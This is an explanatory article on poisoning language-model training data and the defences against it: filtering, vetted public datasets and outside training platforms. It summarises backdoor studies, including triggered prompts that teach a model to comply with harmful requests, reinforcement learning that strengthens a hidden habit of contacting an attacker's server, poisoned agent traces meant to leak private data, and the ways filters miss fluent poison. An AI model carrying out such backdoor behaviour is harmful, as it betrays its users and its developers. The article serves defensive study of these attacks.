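# Keeping poison out of language-model training: data filtering, public datasets and outside training platforms

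## How poisoned data gets into a language model

Poisoning is tampering with training data so that the model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants, is trained on an enormous quantity of text. Training software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model produces similar text. Developers do not write the resulting behaviour by hand, and they can read only a small fraction of the training examples. Somebody who changes a few examples may therefore change the model, and the finished weights do not record which examples produced which behaviour.

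To guard against poisoning, developers commonly filter their data, use published datasets that outsiders can inspect, or hand the training run to a specialist company. Where in the process a precaution acts determines which attackers it could stop.

### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage. The best-documented recent case is Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that released the data and code for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a pretraining mix of about 5.9 trillion tokens. Web pages supplied 76% of it, academic documents 14%, program code 7%, and Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks 0.04%. A shorter round of 100 billion tokens then strengthened maths, code and question answering. More than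 half of that text was synthetic, meaning another model had written or rewritten it. Commercial models use more data. NVIDIA pretrained the model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) on 20 trillion tokens, and filtered or synthetic web-crawl text made up about 49% of the first 15 trillion.

Fine-tuning trains this text predictor to answer questions, using a smaller set of examples, usually prompts paired with good responses. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 was fine-tuned on about 2.25 million of these examples. Most of the prompts came from collections published by other groups or from the institute's earlier projects. Other companies' models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, generated most of the responses.

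In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices, then trains the main model using the reward model's scores of its answers. Olmo 3 was instead trained directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model. This stage used 200,000 prompts, and for the reasoning model no person judged the pairs. A strong model wrote the preferred answer and a much weaker one wrote the rejected answer.

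In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) the model writes its own answers to prompts and an automatic checker scores them. The checker may compare a maths answer with a reference solution, or run a program against test cases. In the common version of the method, the model answers each prompt several times and training favours whatever beat the average:

advantage of an answer = its score − the mean score of all answers to that prompt

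If four of eight attempts are right (score 1) and four are wrong (score 0), the mean score is 0.5. Each right answer has an advantage of +0.5 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one has an advantage of −0.5 and becomes less likely. Olmo 3's reasoning model used about 105,000 such training prompts, nearly all from published datasets. The developer supplies no example answers in this kind of training, so an attacker has none to corrupt. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the poison has to enter through the prompts or the scores.

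The later stages use far less data than pretraining, so a developer could plausibly have software examine every item. They also affect more directly how the model treats its users. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that, for this reason, poison in fine-tuning data gives an attacker more precise control over safety behaviour.

### Backdoors and how researchers measure them

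A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular input, called the trigger, is present. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. Other poisoning has no trigger and changes the model's behaviour in general, for instance how favourably it describes a company.

In an invented example, a firm fine-tunes a cooking assistant on 10,000 questions and answers. A prankster has planted 50 of these pairs, each of which answers a question about rhubarb by praising one brand of custard. Any mention of rhubarb is the trigger. The poisoning rate, the poisoned share of the training data, is 0.5%. After training, the firm asks 200 new rhubarb questions, and the assistant praises the custard in 180 of its answers. The attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted, is 90%.

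Suppose the firm had first run a filter, which is any procedure that removes or rewrites training items before training. The filter removes 40 of the 50 poisoned items and 199 of the 9,950 clean ones. Its true positive rate, the share of poisoned items it catches, is 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of clean items it wrongly removes, is 2%. Even with these respectable rates, about five in six of the discarded items are clean, and ten poisoned items still go into training.

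The poisoning rate alone can't settle whether there is enough poisoned data for an attack to work, because it doesn't show the number of poisoned items. Fifty poisoned items in a corpus of ten million would give a rate of 0.0005%, which sounds negligible. But *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor during pretraining.

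The published figures also need some care because researchers use the same terms for different things. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in a review of 65 papers. Its own definition of attack success allows partial credit, so a mildly toxic answer can count as half a success, while other researchers count each attempt as either a success or a failure. Definitions of the poisoning rate also differ. Graf and colleagues measure the poisoned share of tokens in their training experiments, whereas the review's formula counts items. A short poisoned comment in a corpus of long documents makes up a much smaller share of the tokens than of the items.

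### Why anyone would poison a model

Graf and colleagues consider two aims an attacker might have. One is propaganda, in which the attacker uses a future model to spread particular claims or recommendations to its users. The other is sabotage, such as making the model answer questions on some topic with nonsense or comply with harmful requests that it should refuse.

Theft has become a more practical motive as models have started to work as agents that open files, read email and run code. Natanzi and Tang (2026) observe in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that a failure that would only produce bad text in a chatbot can have outside effects in an agent. A backdoored agent with access to private documents could leak them. Researchers have begun to study this threat, and the experiments in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026)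 concern poison that survives the later training stages and causes the agent to take an action. Finally, an attacker might want a model with a hidden loyalty, which secretly serves one party's interests.

### From the source to the training run

When a training item is a web page, its writer is usually the site's owner, but strangers can also add text through comment sections and openly editable pages. Graf and colleagues assume an attacker who has no more access than any other visitor, cannot see the developer's code or data, and does not know which pages a crawler will collect. This attacker can only post widely and hope that a crawler collects some of the posts.

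Language models also train on data from outside the web. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists public web crawls, datasets from the sharing sites GitHub and Hugging Face, licensed collections, private datasets from other third parties, text by other models, and chats and coding sessions from users who allow it. Training data may also include employees' use of internal model versions. The system card for an earlier generation, Claude 4, also names data-labelling services and paid contractors, as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. A data supplier could therefore tamper with a delivery, and a contributor or user could tamper with individual examples. The maker of a model that writes synthetic answers is also a data supplier, and in the case of Olmo 3 it supplies data on a large scale.

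Outsiders can sometimes get data into the later stages of training as well as pretraining. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* says that anyone on the web can try to poison pretraining data, while attacks on later stages need access that ordinary web users lack. But Olmo 3's training data included more than 76,000 fine-tuning prompts and about 7,000 RLVR prompts from WildChat, a published collection of conversations between the public and a chatbot, so anyone who had used that chatbot could have contributed. Anthropic's *model training notice* likewise covers conversations that users submit as feedback or opt into sharing, as well as those that Anthropic flags for breaking its rules.

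The developer then crawls the web itself, takes copies from Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes them, or does both. Olmo 3 drew on 104 Common Crawl releases. Software extracts the plain text from each page and discards menus and other boilerplate. The stranger has no direct say over these steps. The crawl's operator, which counts as a data supplier here, and the people who write the extraction software control them.

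Cleaning removes most of the documents collected from the web. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion web documents. They blocked spam and adult sites, dropped pages that were too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols, and kept only English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies reduced that to 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies and repeated passages reduced it to 9.7 billion. They then used a small classifier to score each remaining document for quality, left low-scoring pages out of the final mix, and repeated the best ones up to seven times. These steps are meant to remove junk, and none of them tests for tampering. They will probably remove a planted text that reads like spam, but might even repeat one that reads like a good encyclopedia entry several times in the final mix.

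An employee who can edit the cleaning rules could let chosen material through. A software supplier could also interfere at this stage, and even a laboratory that builds a lot of its own tools relies on many suppliers. For Olmo 3, the institute used one outside program to extract text from web pages, another to recognise languages, and Google's Gemma models to screen PDF files for personal information. Natanzi and Tang's list of attackers includes one who tampers with such packages, or with ready-made models and tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens).

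The cleaned data then sits in storage, often for months. During that time, an employee with write access can change the files, and so can the company that owns the disks. Some public datasets are also vulnerable because they are lists of web addresses, and each user has to download the contents. Graf and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that an attacker can buy an address on such a list, which gives an outsider a late chance to tamper with the data.

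The last point of entry is the training run. Training Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 graphics processors, including about 47 days for pretraining and its follow-up rounds. Few organisations own that many machines, and the owner can in principle access all the data, code and half-finished weights on them. Fendley and colleagues distinguish data poisoning, in which the victim trains on bad data with its own procedure, from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the procedure and may change the formula that training optimises. Model poisoning can occur even if every item in the dataset is clean. RLVR also exposes the checker to attack. The institute ran its code tests on Amazon's cloud and had a model from the Chinese company Alibaba grade open-ended chat, so some of the scores used to train Olmo 3 depended on outside suppliers.

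### Three precautions and the attackers they address

Filtering means checking training items and prompts and removing or rewriting the suspicious ones. The checks can use simple rules, statistical tests or another language model as judge. Using a vetted public dataset means training on a published collection that outsiders can inspect and whose sources and processing are documented, instead of on data the developer gathers from its own crawl, users, contractors or AI agents. Using an outside training platform means paying a company to run the training or to supply the machines for it.

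A developer can combine these precautions. Anthropic (2026) describes the training data of Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a mix of public and private datasets, web text and synthetic data, cleaned by deduplication and classification. An attacker can also have more than one role, since a contractor may supply software and an employee may post on the web. The table lists what a supporter of each precaution would claim for it. A dash means the precaution is not aimed at that attacker.

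| Attacker | Filtering | Vetted public dataset | Outside platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger on the web | Removes the planted text | Documented sources and cleaning leave less room for it | – |
| Data supplier | Removes bad items from a delivery | Replaces private deliveries with data anyone can inspect | – |
| Contributor or user | Removes bad examples and prompts | Replaces the developer's own user and contractor data | – |
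| Employee | Catches changes that precede the filter | Outside copies expose an altered file | Keeps the developer's staff away from the run |
| Software supplier | – | – | Specialists vet and update the software |
| Owner of the machines | – | – | Puts a company with stronger security in this role |

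## The case for filtering training data and prompts

The main argument for filtering is that it can catch poison before the expense of training. A developer who finds poison before a training run like Olmo 3's, which took about 56 days, only has to delete or rewrite some items, rather than repeat part of the training or try to repair the finished model. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, sorts defences by whether they act before, during or after training. Defences that act during or after training need access to the model's internals, and those that act afterwards also need a small set of clean data, while most filters need neither.

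Filtering also doesn't require developers to trust the source of their data. A filter examines the item itself, so a developer can run the same checks on a web page, a contractor's delivery, a user's chat or an answer from another company's model. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, could not realistically have supervised everyone who wrote the published prompts it used for Olmo 3.

A filter can be useful even if it misses some poison. Suppose an attacker needs 250 poisoned documents in the final corpus, roughly the number in the earlier experiments that Graf and colleagues cite. If the filter catches 90% of poisoned documents, the attacker has to plant about 2,500, which gives the developer more chances to notice the attack. An outside attacker usually can't see the filter, so they don't know how many documents got through. Developers already run much of the necessary software, so one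 more check that takes little compute would add little to the work of cleaning the data.

### Filters that check the text

The filters that take the least computation are the fixed rules and quality classifiers that developers already use to remove junk. A computer can apply rules to billions of documents, and anybody can see why a rule removed a page. A quality classifier takes slightly more work because the developer must first train it on examples of good and bad documents. Both can also catch poison that happens to look like junk.

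In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) wanted a way to prove that somebody had trained a model on a particular dataset, so they poisoned the dataset to teach any such model a secret response to a secret prompt. The poison made up less than 0.005% of the tokens, and it worked on models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The secret appeared nowhere in the data, so a search for it would have found nothing. But a quality classifier from the chip company NVIDIA rated every poisoned item as low quality.

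This is encouraging because many developers run a classifier of this kind anyway. However, the researchers had not tried to hide the poison. An optimisation program chose the words for their effect on the model, and the printed sample is a jumble of unrelated terms. The researchers expect that further work could make such poison harder to spot. They also don't report how much clean text the classifier would have rejected.

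Perplexity filters use a language model to measure how predictable a passage is. The model reads the passage and gives each token a probability, p, based on the tokens before it. For a passage of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Ordinary prose has a fairly low perplexity, and a string of random characters in the middle of a sentence raises it. The filter removes everything above a chosen threshold, so it can catch a clumsy trigger even if the defender doesn't know what behaviour the attacker wants.

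Fluent poison is much harder to catch with a perplexity filter. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) created poisoned training data that also raises a model's score on a public test, which gives developers a reason to use it. Some of their triggers were topics, and one was a way of formatting the options in a multiple-choice question. They measured perplexity with GPT-2, a small older model, and set the threshold so that the filter removed at most 5% of clean items. It caught 2.8% of the poisoned exam questions, but none of the poisoned tweets and none of the poisoned items in a set of harmless questions on sensitive subjects. The poisoned items were more predictable than the clean ones. Among the tweets, the median perplexity was 59 for poisoned items and 233 for clean ones.

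Counting words can reveal a trigger even in fluent text, because the count covers the relation between the input and the output. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *On Trojans in Language Models*, proposed such a filter for models that label the sentiment of a text. For each word w and each output t, they calculate:

log-likelihood ratio = log [P(w, given output t) / P(w, given any other output)]

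In the earlier cooking assistant example, all 50 answers that praise the custard follow a question containing "rhubarb". Suppose only 10 of the other 9,950 questions contain the word. The two probabilities are then 1 and about 0.001, and the natural logarithm of their ratio is about 6.9. If a word like "oven" is equally common in both groups, its ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. A developer who sorts the words by this logarithm will find "rhubarb" near the top.

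The method needs outputs that repeat, such as "positive" and "negative", so it has little to count when every answer is a different paragraph, unless the developer first groups the answers. Legitimate associations also produce high ratios. For example, "awful" is far more common in negative reviews than in positive ones, and a person or another program has to recognise that this is harmless.

Other filters look for outliers among embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, calculated so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. These filters measure how far each text's embedding lies from the rest and remove the most distant texts. The developer doesn't have to guess the trigger, but the method only works if the poison differs from the clean data in a way the embedding captures.

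Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, found that several existing detectors performed poorly on poison that resembled the surrounding data. Their attacker contributes ordinary-looking maths and programming examples, which make the finished model more likely to repeat other contributors' questions. With 50 poisoned examples, one model reproduced 8.84% of those questions almost word for word, up from 2.38% without poison. The best detector, CVDD, which works with word embeddings, had an F1 score of 0.378 and missed most of the poison. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that really are poisoned, with the true positive rate:

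F1 = 2 × precision × true positive rate / (precision + true positive rate)

A perfect detector scores 1. If precision and the true positive rate were both 0.378, a detector used on data containing 100 poisoned items would catch about 38 of them and wrongly flag about 62 clean ones.

### Filters that use the model's errors

A model's loss on a training example measures how badly it predicts the answer. A poisoned example often has a wrong answer, such as a hostile film review with the label "positive". A model that has learned the task from mostly clean data should predict that label badly, so its loss will be high. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposed removing the examples with the highest loss.

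In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model of 3 billion parameters on data that included 100 wrongly labelled examples. After two epochs, or passes through the data, they ranked all the examples by loss. The 6.3% with the highest loss contained half of the poison. After they removed this portion and trained the model again, it misclassified 35.2% of test cases that contained the trigger, compared with 92.8% after ten epochs without any defence. Accuracy on ordinary cases dropped by 3.0%.

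How much data the developer has to remove depends heavily on when they measure the loss. After six epochs the model had learned the poisoned examples too, and eliminating half of them would have required removing 53.2% of the data, compared with 22.4% using a model that had not yet learned the task at all.

*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) tested the method on poison that teaches a model to refuse harmless questions about a chosen group or subject. In its dataset of 10,000 examples, 1% were poisoned. Removing the half with the highest loss eliminated only 48% of the poison, about as much as removing half of the data at random. The paper attributes this to the original model having already learned to refuse dangerous requests, so that it could easily predict a few more refusals and the poisoned examples did not stand out.

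That explanation is plausible, but Al Mamun and colleagues also trained for six epochs before measuring the loss. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, which used a quite different kind of poison, the filter did no better than chance after six epochs. Al Mamun and colleagues' test therefore can't show whether the filter would have caught the refusals after two epochs.

Wu and colleagues measured the loss after two epochs, and the filter still failed. A randomly chosen poisoned exam question had a higher loss than a randomly chosen clean one only 2.9% of the time, and this almost never happened for the tweets and the sensitive questions. The poison made up between 2% and 10% of the data and repeated one simple pattern, so the models had probably learned it already. The researchers acknowledge that removing the examples with the lowest loss might work better against this attack. A developer who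 doesn't know what the poison looks like would have to guess whether to remove the examples with the highest or lowest loss, or remove both and lose more clean data.

### Judges and rewriting

An LLM judge is a language model that follows a developer's instructions to decide whether each training item is suspicious. The judge in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) first examines up to 1,000 items for signs of a common theme, then writes its own instructions and uses them to check every item. A judge can assess an item's meaning, which word counts and perplexity scores largely don't capture. It is also easy to update, because the developer can describe a newly discovered attack in the instructions instead of collecting examples and training a new classifier.

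LLM judges are slow compared with simple rules. A judge that handled ten items a second would need about three hours for Olmo 3's 105,000 RLVR prompts and less than three days for its 2.25 million fine-tuning examples, but about 31 years for the 9.7 billion web documents left after cleaning. A developer can run thousands of copies at once but has to pay for each. Checking every item with an LLM judge is therefore much more practical for the later stages of training, while pretraining data will usually need a cheaper filter first.

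Rewriting is meant to remove triggers without having to detect them. The developer keeps the items and has a language model paraphrase them. Wu and colleagues measured how well different triggers survive paraphrasing by three commercial models. They were imitating developers who generate new training examples from old ones, but the results also apply to rewriting as a defence. Rare tokens disappeared from every example, and invisible characters survived in at most 0.8% of examples. The formatting trigger survived in every example, and the topic trigger survived in at least 99.58%. The backdoors that used these last two triggers then worked in more than 99% of test cases.

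Rewriting text can remove a meaningless trigger, even one the developer never noticed, while keeping most of the content. It can't be expected to remove a trigger that is the subject of a question, because a good paraphrase preserves the subject.

### What filtering costs

Most of what the filter removed in the cooking example was clean, and the imbalance is much greater when poison is rarer. In a corpus of 10 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, a filter with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would remove about 225 poisoned documents and 100,000 clean ones.

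- Poisoned documents removed: 250 × 0.90 = 225, which leaves 25 in the corpus.
- Clean documents removed: 9,999,750 × 0.01, or about 100,000.

Only about one in 445 of the removed documents is poisoned. A person who spent one minute checking each document to recover the clean ones would need about 1,670 hours. Most developers would probably accept losing 1% of a pretraining corpus, since ordinary cleaning discards much more.

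The developer could add a second filter with the same two rates. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first filter's, removing every document that either filter flags would leave two or three poisoned documents but also discard about 199,000 clean ones. Removing only the documents that both filters flag would discard just 1,000 clean ones but leave 47 or 48 poisoned ones. In practice the mistakes are probably related, because fluent poison on an ordinary subject can get past several kinds of filter. A second filter would then help less than in this example.

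Removing data can also make the model less capable. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, removing 6.3% of the examples lowered accuracy by 3.0%. The researchers compared this with stopping the training early, after two epochs, which reduced the trigger's success rate to 21.4% but lowered accuracy by 4.5%. They point out that a developer normally doesn't know whether an attack is under way. The developer therefore has to decide how much accuracy to give up for protection it may not need.

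A filter may also remove much more from some sources than from others. *TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes a filter for data that combines several media, notes that this could change the make-up of the remaining data. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the median perplexity was 233 for clean tweets and about 25 for clean exam questions, so a single threshold of 200 would remove more than half of the clean tweets and probably very few of the exam questions. Setting a separate threshold for each source would reduce the problem. *TraceGuard* also cautions against treating a removal as proof that the contributor meant harm.

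Some valuable data is easy to mistake for poison, such as the examples developers deliberately include in which the assistant refuses a dangerous request. A filter that removed all refusals would stop the attack studied by Al Mamun and colleagues, but it would also remove the examples that make the model safe. A few hundred such examples, or about 3% of a fine-tuning set, are usually enough, so the researchers suggest that people could check them by hand. They add that this becomes impractical for larger collections.

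### Screening prompts for reinforcement learning

Because the model writes its own answers in RLVR, a training item consists only of a prompt and the answer key that the checker uses. An attacker who controls the data, but not the checker or the training software, can change only those two things. A filter therefore has less to examine than in fine-tuning, where the example answers may also contain poison.

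A poisoned prompt can still change the model's behaviour, because training rewards whichever answers score above the average for that prompt. In their experiments, Guo and colleagues also divided each answer's difference from the average by the standard deviation of the scores.

Suppose a prompt combines a maths problem with a harmful request, and the model earns a point only if it complies with the request and solves the problem. In eight attempts, it does both twice (score 1) and refuses six times (score 0). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each compliant answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each refusal about −0.58. Training then makes compliance more likely, even though the checker examines only the maths. If all eight attempts had been refusals, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the prompt.

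Guo and colleagues used this effect in their attack. They left the answer keys correct, so a developer who solved all the problems again would have found no errors. They added 200 poisoned prompts to each of three datasets, which contained about 8,000 maths problems, 13,000 science questions and 10,000 programming tasks, for an average poisoning rate of about 2%. The table gives the attack success rate, defined here as the share of harmful requests containing the trigger that the model answered harmfully.

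| Model | Before training | After maths | After science | After programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 12.1% | 74.4% | 71.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 13.9% | 67.1% | 61.9% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 10.1% | 64.3% | 60.5% | 62.8% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 24.6% | 73.2% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 9.0% | 75.7% | 72.9% | 76.3% |

The average success rate rose from about 14% to about 69%. When the researchers trained the same models on only the clean data, the rates stayed between about 11% and 26%. They gave the model eight attempts at each request and counted a success if any attempt was harmful, so the rates for a single attempt would be lower. The number of poisoned prompts mattered more than their share of the dataset, and 200 worked about equally well in datasets of different sizes.

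A developer would have had trouble noticing the attack after training. Without the trigger, the poisoned models did about as well in maths, science and programming as models trained on clean data, and they were about as safe. Guo and colleagues also tried four defences on the finished model:

- RPO adds a specially optimised string of text to the model's instructions.
- Self-Reminder adds a sentence that tells the model to refuse harmful requests.
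- CROW retrains the model briefly on 100 clean examples to make its internal activity more consistent.
- CleanGen compares the model's output with that of a second model and replaces suspicious tokens.

On average, these defenses reduced the attack success rate by only about 10%. In a separate comparison, CROW and CleanGen cut the success rate of a backdoor from ordinary fine-tuning to below 30%, but the RLVR backdoor still worked in 57% to 61% of cases. This strengthens the case for catching the poisoned prompts before training, since defenses that help with other backdoors may do little against this one.

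Guo and colleagues did not test any filter on the prompts. They concede that their attack needs long instructions, which are easier to detect than the short triggers common in fine-tuning. Each poisoned prompt also contained a harmful request, which is unusual in a set of maths problems. An LLM judge could read the whole dataset in a few hours and would probably catch many of the poisoned prompts. An attacker might respond with shorter or better disguised prompts, but this experiment does not show that those would work as well.

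### Backdoors that clean reinforcement learning can strengthen

Screening RLVR prompts can't remove a backdoor the model already has. Lai, Carlini and colleagues found in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) that reinforcement learning can make an earlier backdoor much stronger, even when the prompts, scores and software it uses are clean. They poisoned the fine-tuning data of two models, Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. In the poisoned examples, the assistant sends the user's question to an attacker-controlled server and uses the reply in its answer.

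After fine-tuning, the models contacted the server in at most 0.2% of cases, which a developer could easily overlook. After reinforcement learning, they did so for 40% to 98% of prompts like those in the training data and for 13% to 30% of prompts from unfamiliar datasets. The server returned correct answers, so the rare attempts that used it scored above average and were reinforced. In one run, accuracy on the training tasks rose from 44% to 97% while use of the server rose from 2% to 97%. A developer who watched only accuracy would have thought training was going very well.

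In another version, the models contacted the server mainly when the prompt contained a particular phrase. The researchers chose a phrase that is common in published multiple-choice datasets, so the clean training prompts already contained the trigger, and a prompt filter would have had no basis for removing it. After training, Claude Haiku 4.5 contacted the server for about 73% of unfamiliar prompts with the phrase and about 7% of those without it.

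The server could also pass new poison to the model during training. When the server's replies included an advertisement for a brand of 3D printer, Qwen3-8B copied the text into its answers and learned the preference. It mentioned the brand in 7% of answers to new questions about printers at the start and in 68% later, and by then it no longer needed the server to do so. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the advertisement. The advertisement was never in the dataset, so a filter that runs before training could not have removed it.

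The attack needs quite favourable conditions. The training environment has to allow outgoing internet connections, and the attacker has to keep the server running and supply better answers than the model could produce alone. The fine-tuning data also has to contain enough poison. When Lai and colleagues repeated the experiment with less, reinforcement learning did not strengthen the backdoor.

Ordinary safety tools did badly at spotting the behaviour in samples of the models' training answers. Llama Guard 3, a classifier for harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 answers, and none of the 13 involved the server. An LLM judge flagged 22 answers and was right about one. But the researchers think a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool use would probably have caught the calls. They did not try filtering the fine-tuning data, where every poisoned example contained a command to contact the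 attacker's server. A simple rule that listed all the outside addresses in that data could have exposed the backdoor before reinforcement learning began.

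## The case for vetted public datasets over self-collected data

Developers can filter data after gathering it, but they can also act earlier by training on data that other people have had a chance to examine.

A published dataset normally consists of fixed files, and its publisher can post a content hash for each one, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Anyone who downloads a file can recalculate its hash and compare the two. They will no longer match if an employee or a storage company has altered the developer's copy. The owner of a private collection can use hashes too, but a dishonest employee with enough access could change both the files and the hashes. Changing a hash that outsiders have already saved is much harder. A matching hash shows only that the file is the one the publisher released, so it can't reveal poison that was already in the file at release.

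Fixed files also leave an attacker less time to insert poisoned text. Nobody can add text to last year's release of a dataset if the release contains the text itself and not just a list of web addresses. When a developer collects new chats or web pages every day, an attacker can keep trying.

Good documentation lets outsiders trace what went into a model. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) tests methods for telling whether a model trained on a particular text, so its researchers needed to know exactly what was in the training data. For Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, they could list seven kinds of pretraining data from three published collections, and they knew that the largest model had gone through the mix one and a half times. Anyone who found a poisoned page in that mix could estimate how often each model had trained on it.

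Finally, a public dataset has more inspectors. Suppose 50 teams use it and each has a 2% chance of noticing a planted group of documents. The chance that at least one team notices is:

1 − (1 − 0.02)^50 ≈ 64%

The owner of a private collection, with the same 2% chance of finding the documents, would probably miss them. But the calculation assumes that the teams search independently. In practice, many use the same tools to look for the same problems, such as duplicates, so the real advantage of a public dataset is probably smaller.

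### What official guidance recommends

Official guidance supports part of this argument. In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published *AI Data Security* with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends checking that sources use "trusted, reliable, and accurate data" and, "to the extent possible", using only data "from authoritative sources".

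Neither recommendation uses the word "public". Many of the guidance's warnings concern datasets that third parties have assembled or crawled from the web, including the warning that "one cannot simply assume that these datasets are clean". NSA advises users of third-party data to consider requiring a formal certificate that the data contains no known compromised material. It recommends that organisations without the resources for proper checks avoid web-crawled datasets until there are better ways to establish trust.

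In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes the many sources of web-scale data as "a large potential attack surface". To prevent data poisoning in generative AI, it advises publishers to post hashes and downloaders to check them. Filtering can also help, although poison in a large corpus "may be very difficult" to detect. This advice doesn't favour public data over private data, but NIST also observes that few developers of large general-purpose models publish key details about their data sources, so outsiders usually have nothing to inspect.

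OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice for software developers, puts more emphasis on choosing suppliers. Its *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* recommends "only using trusted suppliers", and its *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* tells developers to "Vet data vendors rigorously", record where data came from and track changes between versions. In one of OWASP's example attacks, an attacker poisons a public dataset so that models fine-tuned on it favour certain companies. The research organisation RAND also treats public content as a source of risk. Its *Data Provenance* recommends safeguards that admit only vetted documents to systems that look up documents while answering a question.

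All of this advice is about trusted data, so supporters of public datasets still have to show that publication makes data more trustworthy. Their best argument is that a small company can't audit every supplier or read billions of pages, but it can choose a dataset whose publisher explains each step in building it and whose other users have had time to report problems.

### What vetting involves

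Dolma 3, the data collection behind Olmo 3, is one of the best-documented examples. The Allen Institute for AI published a separate mix for each stage of pretraining: one for the main stage, one for a shorter round that strengthened maths and code, and one of long documents, with 50 billion tokens for the smaller model and 100 billion for the larger one. Ettinger and colleagues also sorted a pool of about 8 trillion tokens of web text into 480 groups, by 24 topics and 20 levels of quality. They did this to choose a better mixture, but an inspector could also use the groups to check whether one topic is suspiciously large or has an odd share of high-scoring pages.

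Other developers often clean published datasets again before using them. In *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a team building a Turkish language model started with the Turkish part of FineWeb2, a public collection of web text, and ran it through their own quality filter. FineWeb2 did not cover the most recent months, so the team collected newer pages from Common Crawl. They cleaned these pages following much the same steps as the Allen Institute did for Dolma 3, and masked personal information. A developer who starts with a good public dataset may therefore still have to collect some data and take on the risks of doing so.

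Using several public datasets gives less protection than one might expect. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) combined several published datasets, then removed exact copies by content hash and near-copies by comparing embeddings. This removed 11.6% of the tokens, and most of the overlap was between datasets made from Common Crawl. DCLM, FineWeb-Edu and the web part of Dolma 3 all come from Common Crawl. Somebody who gets a page into Common Crawl could therefore get it into all three, although each publisher filters the data separately and might remove it.

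The cleaning behind Dolma 3 targets junk, so vetting against an attacker requires additional steps. The NSA recommends that developers check a dataset for malicious material before accepting it, then sign it digitally. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, so it shows who approved the file and whether anyone has changed it. Where feasible, the data should go into a signed database that allows additions but no undetected edits. If the database fails a check at the start of a training run, the developer should abort the run and audit the data.

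A publisher may call a dataset "vetted" after taking only some of these steps, so a developer should find out whether the publisher checked for tampering or only for low quality. Most of these steps would also work on a private collection, but outsiders can confirm some of them when the dataset is public.

### Agents that collect poisoned data

Supporters of public datasets can also point to problems with data that companies gathered from their users. NIST lists three real poisoning incidents, all involving such data. In 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, and users poisoned it in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Attackers also got VirusTotal, a service for identifying malicious files, to misclassify a ransomware program by submitting slightly different copies of it. Each system kept learning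 from new submissions after its release. None of them was a modern language model, though, and NIST considers poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world.

Developers now also use AI agents to collect data. A strong "teacher" model attempts tasks on websites or with software tools, and a program records what the model saw and did at each step. The developer then fine-tunes a cheaper "student" model on these records, called traces. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) studied three ways to plant a backdoor in the student. In each case, the attacker wanted the student to send private information to an outside server when it encountered a trigger.

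They used two benchmarks, τ-Bench and a 165-task version of WebArena. τ-Bench tests whether an agent can use tools to help customers, for example by changing an order in an online shop. WebArena tests whether an agent can carry out tasks on websites. The researchers measured attack success and task success, the share of tasks the agent completed.

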